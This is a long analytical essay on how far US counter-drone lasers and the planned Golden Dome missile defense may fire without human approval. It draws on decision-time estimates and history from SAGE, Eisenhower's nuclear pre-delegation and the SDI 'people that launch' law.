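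On February 26, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away, used a laser to shoot down a border agency drone. The agency had launched it without telling the military task force in the area. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting commercial flights, and kept the restriction until June.

People decided to fire in both cases, so neither engagement was automatic, and neither involved a swarm. Automating the firing step further would not have prevented either mistake. A shared record of friendly flights might have saved the border agency's drone, and a better camera or a longer look might have identified the balloons.

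The closures show that domestic lasers can disrupt air traffic even when no shot goes wrong. A beam that misses its target, or burns through it, continues into the sky behind. Ukraine solved this problem by closing its airspace to civilian flights for the whole war. In the United States, closing the airspace around one city for a single night caused an outcry in Congress. A laser allowed to fire automatically at any hour would need either permanently closed airspace or a reliable way to stop the beam when an aircraft came near.

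Officials tested such a safeguard at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on March 7 and 8. They fired the Army laser from its maximum effective range at the body of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds, and defense officials said it did no damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the safety system would block the shot. According to DefenseScoop, the laser once shut down unexpectedly because it picked up the signal of an airliner miles away that was heading to Albuquerque.

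In April, FAA (2026) announced that lasers with these controls posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The test supports this conclusion for airliners that broadcast a signal. It is less clear how the safeguard would treat an aircraft whose transmitter had failed, as the British Tornado's identification equipment had in 2003, or an object that sends no signal, such as a party balloon.

The agreement that followed also allows pre-approved use of counter-drone weapons under defined conditions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). This form of pre-delegation should reduce the need for emergency closures. The agencies have not published the conditions, so outsiders cannot check whether every shot must be fired by an operator.

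### Do the new directives change who may fire?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in the fall of 2026 to get counter-drone weapons to bases faster. It is dated September 28, and the Pentagon released it on October 2. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists four kinds of approval that the memo is meant to speed up:

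- Authority to operate, which despite its name is a clearance to run a computer system and gives nobody permission to shoot.
- Permission to use radio frequencies.
- Weapons safety reviews, which the services will not repeat for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Legal reviews, which should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information.

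According to the same announcement, the memo does not change the rules on operational use, including those under section 130i. The memo therefore concerns buying and fielding, and the December 2025 policy still governs authority to fire. The announcement does not mention Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo on November 5. The changes described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) concern which legal office handles the reviews. The corrected memo also tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction."

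Four days later, five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems in the United States. The FAA will assess the risk of each proposed system and recommend ways to reduce it. According to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026), the FAA can restrict the airspace if it still has concerns. The remedy the departments named therefore keeps aircraft away from the weapon. The departments did not publish the agreement, so it may also let the FAA stop the weapon's use.

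These documents could still affect automatic fire indirectly. An official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must send the task force a written explanation, while the announcement lists no such duty for an official who approves one. This incentive to approve may be sensible where old paperwork was the only obstacle, but it is riskier where the request is to let an approved laser fire without an operator. Only a setting would change, so the risk depends largely on whether reviewers regard the new mode as a material change that needs a new safety review.

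## What would Golden Dome leave to machines?

Golden Dome is the planned missile defense of the United States. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the program, wants operators to be able to choose how much of an engagement runs automatically, "from none to fully automated," according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). The system would control existing weapons such as Patriot and Aegis, as well as new ones that companies are still developing, such as space-based interceptors.

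### What exists, what is under contract and what is only planned

President Trump ordered the program in January 2025. His order covers missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China, but the first phase is narrower. In September 2026, Guetlein said the priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to finish this phase by 2028, mostly by connecting existing weapons. A second phase, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

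The two first-phase aims have different implications for automatic fire. A small country might launch only a few missiles, which would require few approvals. A decapitation attack targets the officials who might have to approve a response, and it could begin with missiles fired from close to the coast, so even a small one could create a need for pre-delegation.

The United States now defends against long-range missiles with a single layer of ground-based interceptors, which the Pentagon designed for a small North Korean attack. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told senators in April 2026 that the country had no defense against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Four days before the hearing, officials announced Golden Dome's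 first operational site, a base on the Virginia coast that also hosts tests of an Army surveillance sensor.

The program's own main product so far is command software. Guetlein called it a "glue layer" on top of the command systems of existing weapons and made it his top priority for 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026). Nine companies are guiding its development. By late August the program had run two large tests, one in June at White Sands Missile Range. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

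In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the software had "passed with flying colors." DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that details of the tests were scarce. Officials have not said whether the software fired anything by itself in these tests or how long people took to approve its plans, so we can learn little about human control from a successful test of the links.

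Twelve companies hold agreements worth up to $3.2 billion in total for prototypes of space-based interceptors. The companies must pass four tests, which the Space Force calls gates. The first covered designs and components, and all 12 passed it by August 2026. Flight tests start in 2027. Each company that passes the second gate will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will get another $40 million. The fourth gate requires an interceptor to work as part of the wider system. Guetlein has said that the Pentagon will decide on production only after that, and only if the interceptors are affordable in large numbers. American officials have wanted such weapons since the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s but have never fielded them.

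A lack of money may slow all of this. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and Holmes said the program had committed all of its funding. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the special bill was unlikely to pass. Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. In late November, the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a stopgap spending law, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

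The total cost is also in dispute. Guetlein (2026) estimated about $185 billion through 2035 in written testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could do everything in Trump's order. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has not published its design and, according to a budget office official, has refused requests for briefings.

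### How much time each layer leaves

Golden Dome would try to stop a missile at several points in its flight. The table estimates the decision time at each point, using illustrative values. The times in the first two rows start at launch, and the others start when a radar first detects the object.

| Layer | Time until the last useful hit | Tracking | Interceptor flight | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
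| Boost | 180 s | 45 s | 100 s | 35 s |
| Midcourse | 1,500 s | 480 s | 540 s | 480 s |
| Glide, seen only by ground radar | 93 s | 5 s | 20 s | 68 s |
| Terminal | 45 s | 5 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Cruise missile | 140 s | 5 s | 5 s | 130 s |

The glide row repeats the earlier hypersonic glider example. In the terminal row, a radar detects a warhead 300 km away, falling at 6 km/s, and an interceptor that averages 2 km/s must hit it at least 30 km away. In the cruise missile row, a radar detects a missile 40 km away, flying at 250 m/s, and a 1 km/s interceptor must hit it at least 5 km away.

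### Boost phase

A missile is in its boost phase while its engines burn. Its exhaust is bright then, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the chance to hit it lasts a few minutes at best, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*.

In the table, a solid-fueled missile burns for 180 seconds. Satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and establish a usable track. A space-based interceptor that averages 4 km/s then takes 100 seconds to fly 400 km:

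*180 − 45 − 100 = 35 seconds*

If the missile burned for 240 seconds, as a liquid-fueled one might, 95 seconds would be left. An alert officer could approve a single launch in either case. But every second of waiting shortens the interceptor's reach by 4 km, so the country needs more interceptors in orbit to have one close enough.

An interceptor that launches as soon as the track is ready has 135 seconds to fly and can reach 540 km. The area it covers grows with the square of its reach, so a shorter reach requires more interceptors for the same coverage, roughly as follows.

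| Time spent on the decision | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 540 km | 1.0 times as many |
| 10 s | 500 km | 1.2 times |
| 30 s | 420 km | 1.7 times |
| 60 s | 300 km | 3.2 times |

This estimate leaves out the interceptor's height above the missile, which would make waiting even more expensive. The constellation is already large because an interceptor in low orbit stays within range of a given launch site for only about seven to ten minutes, according to Breaking Defense.

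Requiring human approval in the boost phase therefore takes more satellites, and Guetlein has made affordability a condition for buying them. Designers who want a cheaper constellation have a reason to assume automatic fire from the start. If they do, a commander could still require human approval later, but might be reluctant to because it would open gaps in the coverage.

A large attack adds the problem of matching weapons to targets. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect satellites to detect hundreds of launches, with several interceptors able to reach each missile. They think a person would not have time to decide on each shot. A person could still approve fire against all missiles rising from a certain region for the next few minutes and let the software choose the interceptors.

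It is easy to detect a large rocket launch but harder to establish its purpose. Rockets carry satellites into orbit hundreds of times a year, and countries also test missiles. Advance notice and a known launch site can rule out many of these flights as attacks. A launch from a submarine or a truck is harder to identify, and a rocket's destination is hard to predict while it is still accelerating and can turn. The risk of misidentifying a launch is therefore greatest when a single rocket takes off unexpectedly in peacetime, and much lower when a hundred take off at once.

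### Midcourse

An intercontinental missile's warhead spends most of its flight coasting through space after the missile's engines stop. In the table, tracking is complete 8 minutes after launch, and the interceptor, which flies for 9 minutes, must hit the warhead by minute 25. The interceptor must therefore launch by minute 16, which leaves 8 minutes for a decision, enough for several people to confer.

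The available time may not allow a second try. If the second interceptor must hit at 25 minutes, it has to launch at 16. Allowing a minute to assess the first shot, the first interceptor must hit at 15 minutes. With the same nine-minute flight, it would have to launch at 6 minutes, before the track is ready. Commanders then have good reason to fire several interceptors together, which makes the first decision more important.

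The likely error in midcourse is firing at the wrong object during a real attack. With no air to slow it, a light decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead. Guetlein told the Senate that adversaries were adding decoys and other aids to get past defenses. Suppose ten warheads arrive with 90 decoys, and software recognizes 90 percent of the warheads but also mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for warheads. It would select nine warheads and nine decoys, so half of the interceptors would go to decoys and none to the tenth warhead.

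Even with 8 minutes, a person could do little to tell warheads from debris and decoys, because they would rely on the same sensors as the software. Better sensors would help more, and in early 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for satellites that could make this distinction. The midcourse layer allows the most time for human approval, but a person is more useful there for deciding whether the country is under attack than for picking out the warheads.

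### Glide and terminal phases

Even if satellites track a glider from early in its flight, its destination stays uncertain until late. One solution is to split the decision in two, so that a person still chooses the particular target. A commander could identify the glider as hostile and approve its destruction many minutes ahead, and software could later choose which battery fires and when.

Misidentifying a glider seems fairly unlikely once it has been tracked for some time, because few other objects fly for long at several kilometers per second in the upper atmosphere. Returning spacecraft and falling debris do, but they do not maneuver like a weapon. Assigning the right interceptor is harder. The Space Force wants its orbiting interceptors to engage gliders too, and the Missile Defense Agency is developing a separate glide-phase interceptor, but neither is ready.

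The terminal phase, in which a warhead falls toward its target, leaves the least time to respond. Air resistance helps to distinguish warheads from decoys because it slows the lighter decoys more. A warhead falling at 6 km/s is also moving much too fast to be an airliner, so a narrow rule based on speed and direction could work well. The case for automatic fire is strongest in this phase, and it resembles the case for Phalanx.

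The interceptor, however, flies through airspace full of civilian aircraft. A false track can trigger a launch when there is no warhead to hit, and the interceptor's seeker may then find something else, as apparently happened with the American F/A-18 in 2003. Golden Dome may place such weapons around the country. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reported that Pentagon slides showed 11 short-range missile batteries in the United States, and Guetlein has discussed stationing Patriot there.

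### Cruise missiles and drones

A cruise missile in the table leaves defenders more than two minutes, and a slow drone can leave them longer, but the risk of hitting an innocent aircraft is highest in this layer. At 250 m/s, a cruise missile flies about as fast as an airliner, so speed and direction cannot reliably distinguish them. Altitude helps only partly, because airliners also fly low near airports. A small jet with a broken transponder, descending toward a coastal city, could look much like an attack.

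A person can add information missing from the track, for example by calling an air traffic controller or sending a fighter to look. Northern Command, which defends the continental United States, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, routinely intercept bombers and other aircraft approaching North America, according to Air University's *Golden Dome will protect homeland, provide layered defense, leaders say*. But a fighter needs far more than 130 seconds to arrive. Earlier detection would be especially valuable here because it would give people time for checks that software cannot do on its own.

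An attack by large numbers of drones could also use up that time. A swarm launched from a truck near a base might leave an operator only a few seconds for each drone. Automatic fire against the same drones would be easier to justify over a closed military range than beside a commercial airport.

One national setting for automation would fit these differences poorly, because automatic fire could be reckless against anything that flies like an airliner even when it makes sense against falling warheads. Aegis crews already write separate rules for different tracks and directions, and Golden Dome could do the same. Guetlein has said nothing that rules this out, but he has described the choice publicly only in general terms.

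### Who controls the interceptors today?

Northern Command carries out homeland missile defense with ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, under the operational control of Strategic Command, according to *Golden Dome to require unprecedented coordination between U.S. combatant commands*. This chain of command alone does not establish who may order a launch, or how far down that authority passes if senior commanders cannot be reached. Those details would show how much authority the military has delegated in advance.

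A participant in a Pentagon industry day told Defense One that missile defense still requires a lot of manual coordination among the services under extreme time pressure. Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, said about a dozen people are involved in the process that leads to a shot.

Golden Dome will add another organization, Joint Task Force Gold, which Northern Command has set up to operate the new defenses. The task force will depend on weapons from several services, and Guetlein told the Senate that each component would be able to operate independently. That should keep the defense working if an enemy destroys a command center or cuts a link.

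It also means that automation can enter in two places. The shared software can assign weapons to targets automatically, and some of the weapons, such as Patriot and Aegis, have modes in which they fire automatically. A commander who sets the shared software to require human approval needs to know that no battery will fire without that approval. In Hawley's account, an officer who overlooked the batteries' mode set off the launch that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. In a national system, somebody would have to track the modes of many more batteries.

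### Who would change the setting?

Guetlein discussed the issue again on September 14, 2026, in a session with the head of Northern Command listed in AFA's conference program, *2026 Full Sessions* (2026). Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift toward "more and more automation" as an attack speeds up.

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, goes further and argues that machines must run Golden Dome's battle management without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Her reason is that hypersonic weapons and mass attacks leave little time to respond. That is a strong argument for letting software match interceptors to targets, which people could not do fast enough in a large attack, but a weaker one for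 removing people from every decision to fire, since a midcourse engagement can leave minutes to decide.

"The human is the weak point in the loop," Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at Booz Allen, said at an online event in 2025, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). He thought "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios if the system had passed proper checks. Booz Allen is one of the 12 companies developing space-based interceptors, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Biltgen also acknowledged that the idea of AI-enabled interceptors disturbs some people. He said that the program's requirements were still undefined, and checking that software follows its requirements cannot make up for that.

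Wald, Biltgen's colleague, described a more modest change, "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop.'" But Wald's example was software that recommends an intercept. If a person must accept the recommendation before anything fires, the person is still in the loop. Holmes likewise said that AI would "rapidly present options to decision-makers." So people who favor more AI in Golden Dome may disagree about automatic engagement, or may not have decided what they mean by it.

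Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program and accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in time. They object that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. They want to know who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then take on, and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens if an adversary learns what moves the slider. The adversary might, for example, stage a false attack to trigger automatic fire and use up interceptors.

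Guetlein said in August that "the warfighter" would select the level of automation. That term could mean an operator at a console, the head of Northern Command or someone in between. An operator can react faster, but a senior commander is more likely to know whether a war has begun.

The first phase of Golden Dome is supposed to stop decapitation attacks, which an enemy would presumably launch by surprise, while the system was still on its peacetime setting. The captain of USS Stark had the same difficulty in 1987, when he could not switch Phalanx to automatic in time. If a person has to change Golden Dome's setting, that uses some of the time automation was supposed to save. If the software changes it, peacetime human control ends whenever the software classifies the situation as wartime. A third option is to leave automatic fire on at all times against a few narrowly defined threats, but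 then "100% human-in-the-loop" would be untrue even in peacetime.

Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules and rehearse them before any interceptor enters service. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a public warning seconds after a radar detection with no person involved, because people wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches. The example supports preparation and practice, but a false warning mostly sends people to shelters needlessly, while an interceptor fired by mistake can't be called back, so Golden Dome's rules would need stricter conditions than those for a siren. Golden Dome would also have far fewer real launches to learn from, so its builders would have to rely heavily on simulation.

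They also argue that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but "has not yet bought the decision." That seems too strong if they mean command software, since nine companies are working on it and the program has tested it. The claim is more persuasive if they mean the rules the software will apply. They found no award for writing those rules, rehearsing them or proving that they work. They propose a neutral contractor to connect everyone's equipment. This would create business for the integration firms whose readiness they describe, but it could also keep one weapons maker from controlling how the whole system chooses its targets.

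Rules written in advance also need a record of how the software applied them. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that software in military space systems can make important decisions before any accountable person can reconstruct them. For Golden Dome, the record would have to show which setting was in force, who chose it and what the sensors showed. Without it, investigators might be unable to tell whether a mistaken shot came from a bad rule, bad data or a commander who widened the software's permissions too early.

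### Fewer people at the consoles

The Army wants to automate Golden Dome so that it needs fewer soldiers, a reason that has little to do with speed. Francisco Lozano, the general in charge of the Army's missile programs, explained the plan in Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). A launcher today has a crew of at least two or three. For Golden Dome, the Army might put missiles in containers or in the ground, run them remotely and send someone to check on them every couple of weeks.

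Lozano also wants AI to take over part of fire control. The Army would first list everything operators do at each terminal of its air defense command system. It would then identify the data behind each action, write down how a person should use those data to decide, and program software to make the same decision. At certain "trigger points" the software would have to stop and return the decision to a human, because it was "not authorized to make that level of decision."

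These trigger points are the most specific limit on machine authority anyone has publicly proposed for Golden Dome. Whether they keep a human in the loop depends on where the Army places them. If one comes before every launch, the software only prepares the shot. If the software refers only doubtful cases to a human, it fires on its own at everything it classifies as clear, including any friendly aircraft it misidentifies with high confidence. Under such a rule, the software might never have referred the Tornado in 2003 to a human, because the aircraft met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

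The operators who receive the doubtful cases would also have a difficult job, because after spending most of their time watching, they would have to judge the tracks that the software could not resolve. Wald spoke of reducing the dozen people in today's process to "two men in a can." Suppose the software returns 20 doubtful tracks at once and each takes 5 seconds to judge. Two operators would need 50 seconds, which is longer than the time listed in the table for the boost or terminal phase. Twelve operators would need only about 10 seconds. Today's dozen do different jobs, so they could not all judge tracks, but the Army could train some of the people it no longer needs on launchers to help.

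Cutting crews can therefore create the shortage of human attention that others cite as a reason for automatic fire. Smaller crews would save money every year, even if a mass attack never came, so an Army under budget pressure could cut them well before anyone has tested whether the remaining operators can keep up. Lozano planned to draw on the defense of Guam, an American territory in the Pacific where the Army is connecting many of the same weapons and expects a first working version in fiscal 2027. Tests there could measure how many returned decisions two people can handle, and how often they catch a wrong one, before the Army decides how large Golden Dome's crews should be.

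## Was authority to defend the homeland ever widened before?

American plans before Golden Dome also raised the question of who, or what, may open fire in defense of the whole country. In the 1950s the Air Force gave computers a large part in air defense, and President Eisenhower let officers fire nuclear weapons at bombers without asking him first. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, led Congress to pass a law on human control. These cases are close parallels to Golden Dome rather than a random sample, so they can show how authority widened or stopped widening, but not how often it widens.

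### SAGE and BOMARC

In September 1949 an American weather plane landed in Alaska with air samples containing radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Fear of Soviet bombers led the Air Force to have the laboratory develop an air defense network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). It linked 23 sites across the United States and Canada, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

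Radars sent their readings to a SAGE computer over telephone lines. The computer combined them into tracks, took in reports of known air traffic and showed the result on a screen. Operators could ask for information about an object and pointed a light gun at the screen to give an aircraft an identification number. Thelen's *IBM SAGE* compares SAGE to a factory's control system, except that the computer presented its data "for human decisions" before orders went out to fighters and missile sites.

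Once someone had assigned a fighter to a target, the computer calculated the course and could send steering signals directly to the plane. *SAGE Talk Transcript* reproduces a film narration in which an "Intercept Director" supervises from miles away while the fighters lock on to the bombers and fire their rockets.

BOMARC was a pilotless winged missile that could fly hundreds of kilometers and carry a nuclear warhead. Military Wiki dates the decision to control it with the same SAGE computers to 1953, years before either was in service. Backup telephone lines connected each SAGE center to its missile sites, according to Chicago Boyz's *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse*. After launch, the computer steered the missile by radio until it was near the target, where the missile's own radar took over. A fighter pilot might have seen that a supposed bomber was an airliner and held fire. With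 BOMARC, nobody would see the target up close, so the people at the consoles had to identify it correctly before launch.

SAGE widened the defended area to much of a continent and gave the computer most of the tracking and guidance, but people still decided which tracks to attack. The Air Force could defend such a large area without automatic fire because bombers were slow enough to give people time to decide. A bomber flying at 250 m/s takes more than half an hour to cover 500 km.

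By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which SAGE could not stop. That shift probably did more to end SAGE's expansion than any principle about human control.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

The same bombers led Eisenhower to give more authority to people. Antiaircraft weapons of the time often missed fast, high-flying planes, but a nuclear blast could make up for poor aim. By 1961 air defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the historian Christopher Bright. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) presents his research with declassified documents.

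At first, any use of a nuclear weapon required the president's explicit permission. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel led by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the danger of a surprise attack. The panel wanted defenders to engage bombers as soon as warning systems identified them and as far from their targets as possible. It concluded that asking the president would take too long, and in February 1955 it called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads." Eisenhower granted that authority for air defense on April 18, 1956.

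This authority was pre-delegated to officers, not to machines. But the panel argued, as advocates of automatic fire do today, that too little time remained after detection to make the decision in the usual way.

The panel also thought a mistake would do little harm on the ground, because the warheads were fairly small and would explode high in the air. To reassure the public, five Air Force officers volunteered in 1957 to stand beneath a test explosion at 18,000 feet. Bright found little public opposition to the weapons, even from the early antinuclear movement. He thinks activists did not find these weapons especially worrying, though he does not take their silence for approval. Critics of autonomous weapons were later similarly tolerant of ship guns, though a stray shot from one could do far less damage.

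The authority was supposed to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defenses, told a magazine that he did not have to call Washington before firing. He said his officers would probably be on the phone "talking to people when the thing went off." The interview got little attention until The New York Times cited it a year later. The Pentagon then issued clearer rules against discussing the subject in public, but the Archive's account mentions no change to the authority.

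Bright suggests that these may have been among the most dangerous nuclear weapons of the Cold War, because they were so widespread and officers could use them without a new order. Spreading them around the country also created a risk of accidents. In June 1960, four days after a BOMARC site in New Jersey passed a nuclear safety inspection, a helium tank burst there and fire engulfed a missile. Spot checks found no radiation outside the site.

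### Did air defense open the way to retaliation?

Advance authority soon covered more than air defense. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) attributes a February 1957 draft to the departments of State and Defense. The draft required officers to report any use of nuclear weapons to the president immediately. On May 22, 1957, a presidential authorization set guidelines for more detailed instructions. According to the National Security Archive, the later instructions let senior commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command, retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack hit American territory and the president could not be reached.

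The guidelines of May 1957 came only 13 months after the grant for air defense. This sequence fits the worry that an exception made for defense will spread. The National Security Archive (2001) also puts air defense at the start of Eisenhower's decisions on pre-delegation.

However, officials had wider advance authority in mind before Eisenhower signed the first grant. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a national policy paper from March 1956, left it to the president to determine any authorization "given in advance" (passage reproduced in Wellerstein, 2020). The passage concerns nuclear weapons in war generally, not air defense specifically. That same month the secretary of defense warned Eisenhower about slow procedures for transferring nuclear weapons to the military in an emergency. He wrote that a 1955 practice alert had shown that serious delays were possible even without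 an attack to disrupt the officials involved (Department of Defense, 1956). He added that a transfer did not give anyone authority to use the weapons.

These papers suggest that fear of a surprise attack drove both grants. Air defense probably came first because it was the easiest case. The targets were bombers on their way to American cities, and officials expected little harm from the warheads. The first grant may still have made the second easier by giving officials a model to copy. A record of an official citing air defense as a reason to extend the authority would be much better evidence of a slippery slope than the order of the dates.

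The authority to retaliate was also more restricted, because commanders could use it only if they could not reach the president, whereas Partridge described a power he could use even when communications were working. The National Security Archive concludes that presidents accepted "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. In 1968 President Johnson narrowed the instructions further, so that a conventional attack would no longer bring a nuclear response.

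### The missiles that could not follow the order

The Cuban Missile Crisis tested whether leaders could take back some of the air defense authority in an emergency. In October 1962 American commanders feared that Soviet bombers based in Cuba would attack Florida, a direction Eisenhower's planners had not prepared for. The rules for the area allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, who led the joint US-Canadian air defense command, objected to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he already had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some cases, and that most of his Nike-Hercules antiaircraft batteries had no conventional warheads.

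The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. They could enforce it in Florida because the unit on its way there carried 72 conventional missiles. But when a general in the war room asked about the rest of the country, he learned that Gerhart was mostly right, since 34 sites had two conventional warheads each.

The leadership could narrow the authority within days, but earlier purchases had left batteries across most of the country with almost nothing else to fire. A future commander could face a similar problem if the Pentagon buys only enough space-based interceptors for a defense that fires instantly.

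No law ended this form of pre-delegation. The United States retired the last of its nuclear air defense weapons in 1986.

### Who would start the "Star Wars" battle?

By then SDI, which critics called "Star Wars," had revived the problem in a harder form, because its designers wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in the boost phase. In April 1984 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee pressed officials on whether computers would have to decide to fire. According to press accounts, the officials said that there might be too little time for the president to take part. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president this, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said he had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, replied that technology might make mistakes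 impossible. Biden said this convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the program.

Biden's committee and one other asked the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical advisory body, to study missile defense. The office chose to clarify the arguments without settling the dispute. Its separate paper on stopping missiles as they rise listed command and control among the essential elements of such a defense, along with sensing, aiming and power. Engineers therefore had to design human control from the start, but the program was slow to do so. An industry manager quoted in *People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, a 1988 Christian Science Monitor article, knew of "virtually no work" on how people would control the system.

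The newspaper reported a Pentagon timeline that left the commander 28 seconds to switch on the defense, close to the 35 seconds in the earlier estimate for Golden Dome. In 1982, High Frontier, a private group that promoted missile defense, had proposed launching interceptors before any Soviet missile left the ground. That would have given people more time, but they would have had to act on a prediction of an attack.

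Congress responded with section 224 of *Public Law 100-180* (1987), which barred federal agencies from planning, funding or supporting a command system that let boost-phase defenses open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." The section also covered the post-boost phase, when a missile releases its warheads, but not the later phases of flight. Congressional aides called it the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch."

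General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, told a senator that the requirement did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans. He expected little loss of performance if someone decided between 40 and 100 seconds after the Soviet launch. That seems optimistic. If a missile burns for five minutes, an interceptor launched at 40 seconds has 260 seconds to reach it, and one launched at 100 seconds has only 200. At the same constant speed, the later one can cover about 40 percent less area.

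The law also did not clearly require a person to approve each shot. One order to switch on the defense might count as the human decision, after which computers could choose hundreds of targets. According to a report for the SDI office, people would at first make some of the choices about which weapons to use, and computers would take over those choices later. Officials also thought the president might delegate the order to the system's commander in a crisis. Both changes could have happened without breaking the law.

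It is unclear whether section 224 is still in force. The 2025 printing of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which covers the armed forces, summarizes it in the past tense. But a version of the U.S. Code with amendments through December 2025 marks other old provisions as repealed and not this one. If the section is still in force, agencies could not develop the fully autonomous battle management that Sherman reported Porter wants for Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors.

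### Could anyone trust the software?

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped develop software for a Navy attack aircraft, resigned from SDI's advisory panel on battle management in June 1985. He objected that nobody could know whether SDI's software would work. He told The New York Times (1985) that he did not oppose weapons development in general, and he remained a consultant to the Navy.

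He gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Engineers who load a bridge with 10 tons and then 20 can infer how it will hold 15, but a program that has handled 10 targets and then 20 can still fail at 15 because of one wrong instruction. Programmers therefore come to trust large programs by using them under realistic conditions and fixing the faults that appear. For SDI, those conditions would be a nuclear war against an enemy whose decoys and tactics nobody could know beforehand. The war might be over in less than two hours, leaving no time to fix faults. The software might work, but the country would have no good reason to rely on it.

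Some computer scientists disagreed. A draft reply from July 1985, filed under the initials of John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, survives in SAILDART (1985), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The draft concedes that SDI might require new ways to test programs, but says a determined effort by first-class people would have an excellent chance of success. It also alleges that the critics were speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. In December 1985, the panel that Parnas had left replied that the software was feasible if engineers built the defense from loosely connected parts, which they could test separately.

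The panel's reply is the stronger one because it proposes a way to make testing easier. But testing the parts separately can miss faults that appear only when they work together, like the chain of errors that Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment also took a view closer to Parnas's, finding a significant probability that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

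Section 224 could not solve this problem. A commander with 28 seconds might be able to judge whether the country was under attack, but would have to trust the software to handle everything after that.

### What stopped SDI

SDI never got far enough to test the law. By 1990, seven years of research had shown that no system could provide the impenetrable shield Reagan wanted, and the program had tested and discarded many of its technologies, Time reported. In 1991 the House voted to cut annual funding to $2.7 billion and cancel Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in orbit. A Senate committee approved $4.6 billion and kept the interceptors in the program, but favored faster work on ground-based weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Plan OKd by Senate Panel*. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, and the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993.

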